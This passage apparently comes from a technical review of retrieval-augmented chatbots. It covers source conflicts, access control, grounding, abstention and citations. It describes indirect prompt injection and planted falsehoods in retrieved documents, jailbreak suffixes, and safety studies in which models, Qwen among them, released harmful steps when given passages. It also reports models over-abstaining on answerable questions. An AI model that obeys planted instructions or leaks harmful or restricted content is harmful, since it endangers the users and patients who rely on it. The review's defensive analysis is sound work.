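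Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026) note in *EvidentialRAG* that most RAG systems treat retrieved passages as consistent with one another. They propose a system that estimates how strongly each passage supports each claim and keeps unresolved disagreement as uncertainty instead of averaging it away. This can work only if the retriever has found passages on both sides.

A chatbot that finds both sides also has to recognize why they differ, because the right response depends on the type of disagreement. For *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 questions, each with several web pages from a Google search or an earlier test set, and had annotators classify how the pages disagreed. If some pages are just out of date, the answer should follow the newest, but if experts or studies disagree, it should set out the positions neutrally.

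When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered in its reasoning mode, the sources supported 96.2% of its factual sentences. But on questions where opinions or research findings conflicted, only 36.2% of its answers presented the disagreement properly. Many gave a single view or leaned heavily towards one. Measuring groundedness cannot detect this fault, because the sources fully support an answer that reports one side accurately.

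The share rose to 73.3% when the model first had to name the type of conflict, and to 87.9% when the researchers told it the correct type. On questions without any conflict, appropriate answers fell slightly, from 78.4% to 74.7%. A language model graded the answers, and its grades matched human judgement in 89% of a sample of 100.

A prompt like this takes little effort to add and seems worthwhile for questions on which experts differ. But a balanced summary of the hospital's two policies would still leave the doctor unsure when to stop the drug. Someone with authority over both departments has to decide which policy applies, preferably before either enters the index. Conflicts between a passage and the generator's parametric knowledge are a separate problem that tidying the documents cannot remove.

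### Documents that only some users may read

*Enhancing Chatbot Performance in a SaaS Platform Through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rivera, Zapata and colleagues, 2025) describes Selene, a chatbot that the Chilean company Pignus provides to client firms. It answers questions about evaluations of how safely the firms' workers behave. An earlier version read files containing every client's evaluations without separating them by client, so users could reach other firms' data. The developers identified this flaw while planning the new version.

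An operator can apply access rights at three points. Suppose a hospital physiotherapist, who may read exercise plans but not laboratory results, asks what to consider before treating Mrs Jones. The three documents that best match the question are an exercise plan and two laboratory reports.

If the system filters **before retrieval**, it searches only what the physiotherapist may open. The laboratory reports can't take up any of the three places, so the generator gets three permitted passages. The weak point is the record of who may read what, which can be out of date. If the hospital copied its permissions into the index once a night, a nurse who left the ward in the morning could still search the ward's records until the next copy.

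Filtering **after retrieval** means finding the top three passages and then dropping the two from the reports. The generator still receives nothing restricted, but it has only one passage left. This gets worse in a large collection. If a user is allowed to read one document in a hundred, and those documents rank no higher or lower than the rest, the system has to fetch about 300 passages to end up with three. It must also not show a count of hidden results, because that would reveal that restricted records exist.

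Filtering **in the answer** lets the generator read everything and relies on a later check, or on an instruction not to reveal restricted information. The check has to detect restricted information in any wording, including when the answer only implies it. If the chatbot reads Mrs Jones's eGFR and recommends 2.5 mg of saxagliptin, anyone who knows the dosing rule can tell that her eGFR is below 45.

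An instruction to withhold information is weaker than an access rule because the model usually, but not always, follows instructions. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) advise developers to treat the operator's hidden instructions as "potentially recoverable configuration, not secure storage". The same reasoning applies to retrieved passages because they are in the same context as those instructions.

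Filtering before retrieval is therefore the best default, with a check on the retrieved passages as a backup. Restricted text can still leak in other ways, such as through stored answers. Booth and colleagues plan to store answers to common questions for their chatbot to reuse. This is harmless at the NCCoE, where the knowledge base consists of the institute's own publications and every trusted user has the same rights. In a hospital, a stored answer written for a kidney specialist could reveal restricted text to a porter who later asked the same question.

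Selene's new version checks each user's login and role before a question reaches the search. Rivera and colleagues are less clear about what happens next. In one place they say the retrieved text is filtered by the user's role and permissions, and in another they say the design avoids relying on filtering at retrieval. Checking who is asking protects restricted documents only if the search uses that information to exclude them.

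The developers documented a serious flaw and a sensible repair, but they didn't measure whether the repair works. Their evaluation used 23 test questions and eight measures, including relevance, bias and toxicity, but none of the measures covers leaks between clients. A basic test would be to log in as a user of one firm and ask about a named worker at another.

### Planted falsehoods and hidden instructions

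Natanzi and Tang describe an attacker who controls a web page, PDF or email that a system may later retrieve. The attacker can use the document to plant a falsehood, such as a wrong dose (a form of data poisoning), or to give the model an instruction (indirect prompt injection). Neither attack requires access to the chatbot, because the retriever delivers the text.

Both exploit the way a generator reads. The formula *r* = *G*(*i*, *D_k*, *q*) makes the operator's instruction, the passages and the question look like separate inputs. In practice the system joins them into one stretch of text, where ∥ means "followed by":

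$$r = G(i \parallel d_1 \parallel \cdots \parallel d_k \parallel q)$$

The system can label the passages as documents, and developers can train a model to put the operator's instructions first. But the labels are part of the same text as the passages, and a trained model can still disregard them. A similar weakness in databases, SQL injection, let text typed into a form run as a command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the typed text separately, so that the database never executes the text. Current language models have no comparable way to guarantee that text in a document won't be followed as an instruction.

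Separate channels for commands and data would stop hidden instructions but not a false dose planted in a document, because the dose is data and the generator is supposed to use the data it receives. The outdated passages that Ouyang and colleagues tested give some idea of the effect. A planted passage could do more harm, because its author can give it a recent date and match its wording to likely questions.

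Planted falsehoods may be rare in ordinary web searches. The annotators working with Cattan and colleagues attributed conflicts to misinformation for only five of the 458 questions, probably because search engines rank unreliable pages lower. A hospital's retriever that ranks passages only by similarity lacks this protection.

Natanzi and Tang list the main defences, including labels recording each passage's source, lists of approved sources, and limits on what the system may do. They match defences to attacks in tables but give no success rates, so the case for each defence rests mainly on what its design can block. They also warn that individual defences rarely combine well.

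Recording **provenance** lets the retriever exclude text from unknown authors, but it doesn't show whether a text is still true. If DBT's explanation is correct, recording provenance would not have prevented the wrong registration fee, because the old page was a genuine government page.

**Limits on who can write to the index** protect against both kinds of planting. At the NCCoE, an attacker would have to get text into one of the institute's publications or tamper with the index. A hospital that indexes referral letters and patients' emails lets outsiders supply text to its generator. It could keep these documents in a separate index and never search that index when answering questions about doses.

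**Separating privileges** limits the damage once an instruction gets through. Suppose a doctor asks the chatbot to summarise a referral letter that contains a hidden instruction. The chatbot has the doctor's access rights, so filtering by those rights won't stop it from retrieving other patients' records. If it can only show text to the doctor, the records go to someone who is allowed to read them, but if it can also send email, they could leave the hospital. A system that reads letters from outside should therefore need a person's approval to send messages.

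The NCCoE chatbot only answers questions, so the possible damage is small. Booth and colleagues still name data poisoning as a key concern, and they use the support check to make prompt injection less likely to succeed. But the generator runs that check, so an instruction that misleads it when it writes an answer may also mislead it when it checks the answer. A dose taken from a planted passage would also pass, because the passage supports it.

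## From retrieved text to answer: grounding, gaps and abstention

Passing a support check shows at most that an answer is grounded. The answer must also be correct and complete to be safe to act on, and none of these properties guarantees the others.

### Grounded, correct and complete

An answer is grounded, or what Gan and colleagues call faithful, if the retrieved passages support it. It is correct if it agrees with a reference answer, and complete if it includes everything the person needs to act on it safely.

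Suppose a nurse asks which number to ring when a patient's heart stops. The hospital's emergency number is 2222, as in most British hospitals, but staff in its separate outpatient building have to ring 999.

The retriever might find an old page that gives the number as 3333. If the chatbot repeats it, the answer is grounded but wrong. If the retriever finds only instructions for chest compressions, the generator may supply 2222 from its parametric knowledge, which makes the answer correct but ungrounded. That does no harm here, but the generator would have been just as likely to write 2222 in a hospital with a different number. The retriever might also find the current policy, and the chatbot might answer "2222" without mentioning the outpatient building. This answer is grounded and correct, but dangerously incomplete for a nurse who works there.

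Of these three answers, a support check would block only the ungrounded one, even though it is correct. To notice what the last answer omits, a tester needs a list of what it should contain.

### Relevant passages that don't settle the question

A passage can be relevant without containing the answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore ask whether the context is sufficient. They call it sufficient if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in it, and insufficient if that information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

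*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, a later article by two of the researchers (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), gives an example. The question asks which laboratory had the room 404 that gave the web's 404 "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage explaining that 404 errors come from mistyped addresses or deleted pages is on the subject but doesn't name a laboratory. A passage that places the room at CERN, the European physics laboratory, is sufficient to answer the question.

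A system can apply this definition while running because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. For the same reason, a sufficient context can support a wrong answer. The old page with the number 3333 is sufficient, and so is the passage about CERN, even though the story about the room is generally regarded as a legend.

Joren and colleagues chose 115 hard pairs of question and context and had people label them. The context often mentioned the right person or thing without answering the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, labelled the same pairs and matched the human labels on 93%. Searching the context for the known right answer matched them on 81%, but a running system can't use that method because it doesn't have the answer.

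The team also had several models answer the questions. People had labelled the context as sufficient for 63 of them and insufficient for 52.

| Model | Sufficient context: correct / abstained / wrong | Insufficient context: correct / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% / 11.1% / 3.2% | 9.6% / 53.8% / 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% / 1.6% / 14.3% | 9.6% / 50.0% / 40.4% |
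| GPT-4o | 82.5% / 4.8% / 12.7% | 23.1% / 61.5% / 15.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% / 3.2% / 25.4% | 9.6% / 55.8% / 34.6% |

Claude would have ranked as the safest of these models by a wide margin if they had been tested only with sufficient context. But with insufficient context, it gave more than twice as many wrong answers as GPT-4o. The samples are small and the models date from 2024, so the ranking is now only of historical interest.

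On this set, the models abstained more often than they answered wrongly when the context was insufficient. On larger public question sets, where Gemini supplied the labels, wrong answers often outnumbered abstentions. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without any passages and 66.1% with insufficient ones. The second figure covers only questions with insufficient passages, which may have been harder, so the passages may not explain the whole increase.

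The models also correctly answered between 35% and 62% of the questions with insufficient context on the public sets. Some of these answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. In other cases the model filled a gap from parametric knowledge, or the passages cleared up an ambiguity in the question without answering it. A system that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would lose these correct answers.

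### Newer models

The most thorough recent test, *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), uses a copy of the wiki for the video game Minecraft, frozen at 31 March 2025. It tests 27 models on 700 questions answerable from the copy and 300 about features documented only later. One of the questions is how many armour points "copper horse armor" provides. The answer is 4, but the frozen wiki lists only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour. Gemma 4 31B pointed this out and abstained, while Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armour did not exist in the game and therefore provided 0 points.

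Thakur and colleagues count such a denial as a failure, because the model had no grounds for it. A hospital chatbot would make the same mistake if it told a doctor that a drug did not exist, when the regulator had approved it after the index was last updated.

| Condition (average over 40 model settings) | Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
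| No retrieval | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search, five passages | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further searches at the model's request | 46.4% | 69.3% |

Retrieval greatly increased correct abstention in Thakur and colleagues' study, whereas Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less with retrieval. The two teams measured abstention on different sets of questions. Joren and colleagues included all questions, even those that the passages had made answerable, while Thakur and colleagues included only those where abstaining was right. A list of known armours may also make a missing one obvious.

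Further searching added little accuracy and made the models less cautious. GPT-OSS 120B, for instance, correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but then searched again, found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. Adding query rewriting and reranking, two common ways to improve retrieval, reduced correct abstention in all 12 models tested. The two-retriever calculation assumed this kind of effect. The experiment covers a single game and doesn't show whether the extra text or the follow-up queries made the models less cautious.

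Larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date predicted how well a model abstained. Other tests also give little reason to trust a new model on this point without measuring it:

- *SAGE-QA* (2026) used SQuAD 2.0, an established reading test in which some passages lack the answer. Frontier models answered 8.5% to 11.3% of the unanswerable questions, and open-weight models without extra training answered 29% to 51%. The test dates from 2018, so models may have seen it in training.
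- Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, altered passages to make answerable questions unanswerable, for example by removing a fact or adding a contradiction. The best of more than 30 models abstained for the right reason in 73.0% of cases with one document and 47.4% with several. A model that abstained but gave the wrong reason scored nothing, so these figures understate plain abstention.
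- *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) is a multiple-choice test, so it varies the answer options instead of the passages. With the right option present, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63% of questions. Replacing the right option with a wrong one raised abstention by only five percentage points on average over eight models. How often these models abstained depended far more on the model than on whether a right answer was available.

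### Passages that almost answer

Some retrieved passages that lack the answer do more harm than others. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) cites earlier findings that random passages do little harm, that distracting ones make answers worse, and that strong retrievers return the more distracting kind. According to *MUDDLE* (2026), some off-topic documents can even improve answers.

A single conflicting document can make a model much less accurate. In *Sieve and Sage* (2026), a model correctly answered 35.1% of questions from MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, when the context contained the answer, but only 22.8% when one document was changed to conflict with the evidence. *CLADE* (2026) describes models that stop abstaining and guess when a passage narrows the answer down without settling it, such as by naming the family but not the species.

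Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, compared the effects of missing and false evidence on the same questions. Setiawan tested three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, and instructed them to abstain if the information was insufficient. In the missing condition, the models read five passages that the retriever had ranked highly but that lacked the answer. In the misleading condition, one passage contained a false answer because Setiawan had replaced the key name, year or number. In a passage about the singer of a song, for example, "Anne Archer" replaced "Tami Lynn".

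The models answered at most 1% of the questions when the evidence was missing, but 41.6% on average when given one misleading passage. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted falsehood. The models had followed their instruction, which was to check whether the context contained enough information, and a false passage does. Setiawan didn't test large models, which may notice more of the falsehoods.

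### When a passage contradicts what the model learned

When a passage conflicts with what the generator learned in training, the generator usually follows the passage, provided it reads well. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models tended to reject crude substitutions but followed fluent false passages 96% of the time. In its own tests, four of five models followed the passage in at least 94% of cases, whether or not they had been certain of the answer beforehand. Across all the methods tried, only 4.3% of the answers that Setiawan's models gave from misleading passages were correct.

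The preference isn't absolute. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models did worse whenever a task required them to contradict what they had learned, and that they relied more on their own knowledge when a passage was implausible. This tendency offers some protection against crude forgeries, but it could also make a model rely less on a correct passage that reports a surprising change in guidance.

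Even irrelevant text can stop a model from using what it has learned. *Three Regimes* cites an experiment in which models disregarded their learned answer in over 60% of cases when given a passage, relevant or not. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gave a model three true but off-topic passages and told it to answer only from the context. The model abstained in all 147 runs. Without any passages, it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly, about six percentage points more than with ordinary retrieval, because the retriever sometimes missed the relevant text. For example, the model had learned that Colin Kaepernick played for the San Francisco 49ers, but with the retrieved passages it replied that it lacked information.

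A hospital may prefer a chatbot that is told to answer only from retrieved text over one that gives doses from the model's memory, but the same instruction leaves the model with no basis for rejecting a false passage.

Passages can also contradict one another. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 detected every such contradiction and abstained, while many other models relied on one source. But Claude also abstained most often on questions it should have answered, at 25.9%, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

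### Ways to make a generator abstain

**Instructions** are the easiest method to apply. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) asked models three-part questions and supplied material that often covered only one or two of the parts. Without further guidance, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. When one added sentence told the models to answer only from the material and point out anything it didn't cover, the rates fell to 0% and 6%, though Llama then also withheld 7% of the answers it could have given.

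The models still made a less visible error, stating claims more strongly than the material did. For example, "most programmes require 6.5" became a flat requirement of 6.5. In a hospital, "usually safe" could become "safe" in the same way. Estimates of how often this happened depend on the grader. One LLM judge found added claims in 2% of Claude's answers on covered parts and 8% of Llama's, while a stronger judge found them in 17% and 19% of the same answers. The study is a pilot with 30 cases, all written by one person.

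**Sufficiency checks** use a second model, instead of the generator, to decide whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question. This model can be a rater like the one Joren and colleagues built. It runs before the generator answers, and if the passages are insufficient, the system abstains or searches again. Searching again has its own risk, as the Minecraft results suggest, and no sufficiency check can detect a false passage.

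**Confidence thresholds** use the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. For open models, Joren and colleagues obtained this estimate by sampling 20 answers to each question and repeatedly asking the model whether an answer was correct. Because so many calls to commercial models would be expensive, they instead asked those models for their two most likely answers and the probability of each. A simple statistical model then combined the estimate with the sufficiency label to predict the risk of a wrong answer, and the system abstained when that risk was too high.

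In the better cases, combining the sufficiency label with confidence raised the share of correct answers, among the questions the model answered, by 2–10% compared with confidence alone. The largest gains came on HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from two articles. The label did not help Gemma on Musique, a harder set on which it got few answers right.

Confidence estimates need checking against real outcomes. When Muhamed and colleagues asked models how certain they were, the models reported maximum confidence in more than 73% of responses, while accuracy was between 40% and 69%. The wording of an answer is no better a guide to its reliability. In *BLUFF-1000*, a test of seven models, systems often failed to sound less certain when the evidence got worse.

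**Clarifying questions** are useful when the missing fact has to come from the user rather than the knowledge base. When the doctor asks about saxagliptin without giving the patient's eGFR, passages that list both doses are sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition, because they show what the answer depends on. The chatbot could state both doses with their conditions or ask for the eGFR. Asking is safer if the doctor might read only the first line, but it adds a step. Clarifying questions rarely earn credit on benchmarks. Muhamed and colleagues, for instance, let models either answer or give a code for their reason to abstain, so even a good clarifying question could not earn points.

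### What abstention costs

Rashtchian and Juan describe the trade-off with two measures. Coverage, *c*, is the share of questions the system answers, and selective accuracy, *p*, is the share of those answers that are correct. The share of all questions that get a wrong answer is then:

$$W = c\,(1-p)$$

Suppose the hospital's chatbot answers 90% of questions and gets 95% of those right. It then gives 45 wrong answers per 1,000 questions. With a stricter threshold, it answers 70% and gets 98% of those right, so it gives 14 wrong answers. The hospital avoids 31 wrong answers but loses 169 correct ones. If an abstention counts as zero, the stricter threshold is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about five and a half times as much harm as a correct one does good. Selective accuracy alone doesn't reflect the lost answers, since a chatbot could score 100% by answering one easy question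 and abstaining on the rest.

Setiawan's experiment shows how steep the trade-off can be. Besides instructions, it tested two checks that use a second answer, which the model gives without seeing any passages. One makes the system abstain if the model is confident in this second answer and it differs from the answer based on the passages. The other uses a separate model to look for passages that contradict the second answer.

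| Method | Questions answered with good passages | Questions answered with a misleading passage |
|---|---|---|
| No advice on abstaining | 91.7% | 58.2% |
| Instruction to abstain if information is insufficient | 79.3% | 41.6% |
| Instruction and step-by-step reasoning | 78.5% | 37.8% |
| Comparison of the two answers | 33.4% | 13.3% |
| Search for contradicting passages | 54.7% | 14.0% |

Comparing the two answers prevented most errors from misleading passages, but it also left two-thirds of the questions with good passages unanswered. Searching for contradictions left fewer of those questions unanswered. Both checks rely on the model's memory, so they fail when the memory and the passage contain the same wrong answer. Setiawan presents them as a way to study the problem, not for deployment.

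Training a model to abstain can have a similar drawback. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a version of a small Qwen model trained for this purpose. It abstained correctly on 89.3% of the unanswerable Minecraft questions, compared with 35.7% for the original model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. But in *SAGE-QA*, extra training reduced three open-weight models' errors on both answerable and unanswerable questions. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don’t Know?*, also found that training could reduce needless abstention, although better decisions about when to abstain didn't necessarily improve overall accuracy.

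### Citations and the claims they support

A chatbot can produce citations in several ways. Often the system numbers the passages in the context and instructs the generator to write the matching number after each claim, and the display turns that number into a link. The generator can get the number wrong, as it can any other word. In other systems, the generator writes the answer first, and a program then looks for the passage that best matches each sentence. The program may find support for a claim that the generator took from memory, so the link doesn't show where the claim came from. The simplest systems list all the retrieved documents below the answer and leave the reader to match claims to documents.

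*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes citations of sources that don't exist from citations of real sources that don't support the claim. Taking every link from the index largely prevents invented sources, but the linked page may still not support the claim.

Published measurements of support vary widely, and most of them concern systems that search the open web:

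- *DeepTRACE* (2025) found citation accuracy of 40% to 68% in three search engines that write answers. Even when one of the listed sources supported a claim, the engines often cited an irrelevant one.
- *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* quotes a 2025 benchmark of research tasks on which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On a newer benchmark, which uses tasks from users of the search service Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.
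- *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined reports by 14 models. The links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but support for the specific claim was the weakest of the three qualities measured. Deeper searching weakened it further, while the links looked as good as before.

The tasks and grading rules differ too much for these figures to show a trend. A chatbot with a small, well-kept knowledge base may do better than a web search, but its operator would have to measure that. A linked page may be on the right subject without supporting the claim, so a reader who checks only that the page is relevant has not verified the claim.

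Chatbots also leave most of their search results uncited. According to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), ChatGPT cited 13.3% of the pages in its search results, Claude 19.9% and Grok 1.8%. Many of the uncited pages were probably irrelevant. But if one of them contained an exception that the answer omitted, a reader who checked every citation would find the answer fully supported and miss the exception.

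## Harmful requests: how retrieval changes what a safety-trained model will say

Some people ask chatbots for help with committing a crime or hurting someone, and developers train language models to refuse. Most of this training uses requests without retrieved passages, so an operator who adds retrieval needs to know whether the model will still refuse.

### The same questions with and without passages

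An and colleagues asked the models each of their 5,592 harmful questions both alone and with five passages from Wikipedia. The questions came from nine existing test sets and covered 16 categories of risk, including malware, fraud and misinformation. The researchers used BM25 to retrieve the passages from an index of about 20 million. They instructed the models to use only these passages, but letting the models also use their own knowledge gave nearly the same results. Meta's Llama Guard 2 classifier labeled each answer safe or unsafe.

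The table shows the share of unsafe answers for seven of the eleven models. The last two columns separate questions whose passages contained no harmful answer from those whose passages did. The figures for all passages combine these two columns.

| Model | No passages | All passages | Harmless passages | Harmful passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 8.8% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
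| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 9.2% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 12.8% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B V0.3 | 20.5% | 37.1% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

Eight of the eleven models became markedly less safe when given retrieved passages. An and colleagues conclude that the safest model without retrieval will probably also be the safest with it, and their rankings mostly support this. But a test without passages could not distinguish between the best models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3-8B both gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of questions without passages, but with passages Llama's rate was about nine times Claude's.

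The kinds of unsafe answer changed too. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers in seven of the 16 categories without passages and in all 16 with them. All the models received the same passages, but different categories got worse in different models, so the passages cannot fully explain the change.

### Harmful answers from harmless passages

Wikipedia does contain some dangerous information. To find out how much of it had reached the models, An and colleagues had two language models check the passages, and counted a set of five as harmful if both models flagged at least one passage in it. Only 5.3% of the sets contained a harmful answer to the question, mostly on malware. For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate of unsafe answers then breaks down as follows:

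$$0.947 \times 7.9\% + 0.053 \times 31.5\% \approx 7.5\% + 1.7\% \approx 9.2\%$$

Harmful passages made an unsafe answer about four times as likely, but they were so rare that 81.8% of the unsafe answers came when the retrieved passages were harmless. If the operator had removed every harmful passage, and the model had then answered those questions as it did the others, the share of unsafe answers would have fallen only from 9.2% to 7.9%.

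Requiring both models to agree prevents false alarms but misses some harmful passages, so the true share of harmful sets may be higher than 5.3%. That share would have to be about 28% for harmful passages to account for the whole increase, assuming Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers at its original rate of 0.3% with harmless passages and at 31.5% with harmful ones. An error that large seems unlikely, especially since An and colleagues also checked a sample of documents by hand.

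The researchers read some of the unsafe answers that the model gave when the retrieved passages were harmless, and saw two patterns. In some answers, the model used harmless facts for a harmful purpose. For example, it turned a passage on how police track vehicles into advice on evading the police, and a passage on how to counter climate change denial into a speech promoting it. In others, the model added harmful details from its parametric knowledge, despite an instruction to use only the documents.

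An and colleagues suspect that both patterns arise because answering from documents differs from the task on which developers trained the model to refuse. Relevant passages may also make the topic look acceptable, and once the model starts to answer, it draws on whatever it learned in training. This is plausible, but they could not confirm it because they studied the models' answers and not their internal workings.

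A test with harmless questions might not reveal that a model adds learned details to harmful answers. When An and colleagues paired harmless questions with random passages, Llama-3-8B answered only 0.3% of them correctly, which suggests that it rarely relied on its memory. Phi-3-Medium answered 28.8% correctly. An operator who saw Llama-3-8B's score could reasonably have concluded that the model keeps to its documents, yet it added learned details to some harmful answers.

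Gemma-7B was the only one of the eleven models whose rate of unsafe answers fell, partly because it is weak at answering from passages. Overall, it looked slightly safer than Llama-2-70B, but it gave unsafe answers more often when the passages contained a harmful answer (15.9% against 11.2%). Its weakness with passages doesn't fully explain its safety, because it also refused most harmful questions when it had no passages to read.

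Retrieval can also protect a model. Attackers sometimes jailbreak a model by adding computer-optimised text to a request to stop the model from refusing. An and colleagues created such texts for 50 questions that Llama-3-8B had refused both with and without retrieved passages. The texts usually worked on the model alone but mostly failed once it had passages to read. Optimising the texts with the passages included helped, but adding them to the request also changed the search, so the retriever returned different passages and the attack often failed again. A team that tested only the model would overestimate the danger from these attacks and underestimate the danger from plainly worded questions.

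### Separating the topic from the answer

An and colleagues left the choice of passages to a retriever, so they couldn't control how much of an answer each set contained. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, chose the documents themselves. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write harmful questions from Wikipedia articles that contained the answers, and used 346 of these questions, covering 20 types of harm. They put each question to five small open models under four conditions:

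- without documents
- with a document that contained all or part of the answer
- with documents, usually three, on the same topic but without the answer
- with documents, usually three, chosen at random from harmless subjects

Another language model checked that the answer was present or absent as intended. The table shows how often each model gave the correct answer to a harmful question, so a lower figure is better.

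| Model | No documents | Answer present | On topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

All five models gave far more harmful answers when a document contained the answer. Llama and Phi still held back. With the answer present, they answered 88% and 92% of a separate set of harmless questions correctly, but only about 41% of the harmful ones. Qwen scored almost the same on both sets (82.4% harmless, 82.9% harmful), and Ministral scored slightly higher on the harmful questions (84.4% harmless, 90.7% harmful). The two sets differ in difficulty and grading, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little sign that safety training restrained Qwen or Ministral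 when the answer was present.

A correct answer can be harmless if it only describes a historical event, and an incorrect one can still be dangerous. Indira Saravanan and Fraser therefore also had three automated judges assess every response, and counted it as harmful if at least two rated it so. By this measure too, all five models gave harmful responses most often when a document contained the answer. When the documents were only on topic, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave harmful responses about as often as without documents, or less often, while Phi's rate was slightly above its very low rate without documents.

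Qwen was the main exception. On-topic documents made it clearly more harmful than no documents, although its share of correct answers barely rose, from 15.9% to 17.3%. Most of the additional harmful responses must therefore have contained something other than the expected answer. In one case, Qwen refused a question about a chemical weapon when it had no documents. With on-topic documents, its response said that the documents lacked the information but listed steps anyway. The steps could not have come from the documents, so this is the release of parametric knowledge that An and colleagues described.

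Random documents gave the safest results for every model, which is evidence against the idea that any long text in the context weakens a model's refusals.

### Refusal and abstention

The good results with random documents partly reflect missing information. A model refuses when it declines a request because the request is harmful, and abstains when it declines because it lacks the information. Many safety tests count both as safe. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser separated the two, they found that abstentions generally became more common with on-topic documents and more common still with random ones. For example, they asked Phi-4 about a violent method described in a particular book. Without documents, it replied that it couldn't help with harmful activities and suggested where to find support. With documents about gardens and plants, it said only that the documents didn't mention the book.

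Refusing and abstaining are both harmless replies, but an abstention may change when the knowledge base does. Suppose a hospital's chatbot can search only ward policies, and testers ask it how to poison someone unnoticed. It finds nothing relevant and abstains every time, so it passes. The hospital then adds its toxicology guidelines, which doctors need for treating overdoses. The model is the same, but it now has documents that could help a poisoner. Ministral gave correct harmful answers to under 1% of questions when it was given random documents, and to 91% when the documents contained the answer. To find out whether its chatbot refuses, the hospital has to include tests in which the retrieved passages contain the harmful answer.

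Counting refusals can also make a model look less safe than it is. When asked how to intercept network traffic, Phi-4 explained that doing so without permission is illegal, and then described how to protect a network. It didn't refuse, but the answer was harmless and probably useful.

Other responses begin like abstentions but then answer the request. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used a language model to sort declined requests by the reason given, and two people who checked 100 of its decisions agreed with about 85%. Nearly all the disagreements were over responses they did not consider refusals, such as one in which the chatbot said it had no documents on the subject and then gave an informative answer from general knowledge.

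### Judges that disagree about harm

The three judges in the benchmark were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI. They flagged fairly similar shares of the responses (14.1%, 16.9% and 19.6%), but often not the same ones. Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard, but only 0.47 and 0.48 between ShieldGemma and the other two.

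The judges differed most on particular types of harm. ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of responses to questions about fraud, while Llama Guard flagged 14.8% and WildGuard 16.2%. On assault, ShieldGemma flagged 26.0% and Llama Guard 8.2%. ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, and most fraud fits none of these well. A bank that relied on ShieldGemma alone could conclude that its chatbot almost never helps fraudsters. A majority vote only partly solves the problem, because when one judge misses a type of harm, a response counts as harmful only if both of the others flag it.

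Despite these disagreements, the judges' ratings followed broadly the same pattern across the four conditions, so the differences between conditions are more trustworthy than any single percentage. The same caution applies to An and colleagues' results, because their judge disagreed with a second one on 15% of the answers used to compare them. That is large next to a rate of 9.2%, so the true rate could be quite different. The judge's errors are less likely to explain the increase from 0.3% to 9.2%, because the same judge assessed the answers with and without passages. They could explain part of it if the judge was more likely to flag answers that borrowed text from passages on dangerous subjects.

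### Why the studies differ on harmless documents

Both studies found that models that refuse harmful questions may answer them when given documents, and that the risk is greatest when the documents contain the answer. Their results differ for documents that are on topic but harmless. An and colleagues found that such documents raised Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers from 0.3% to 7.9%, while in the newer benchmark the closely related Llama 3.1 8B stayed near or below its original rate.

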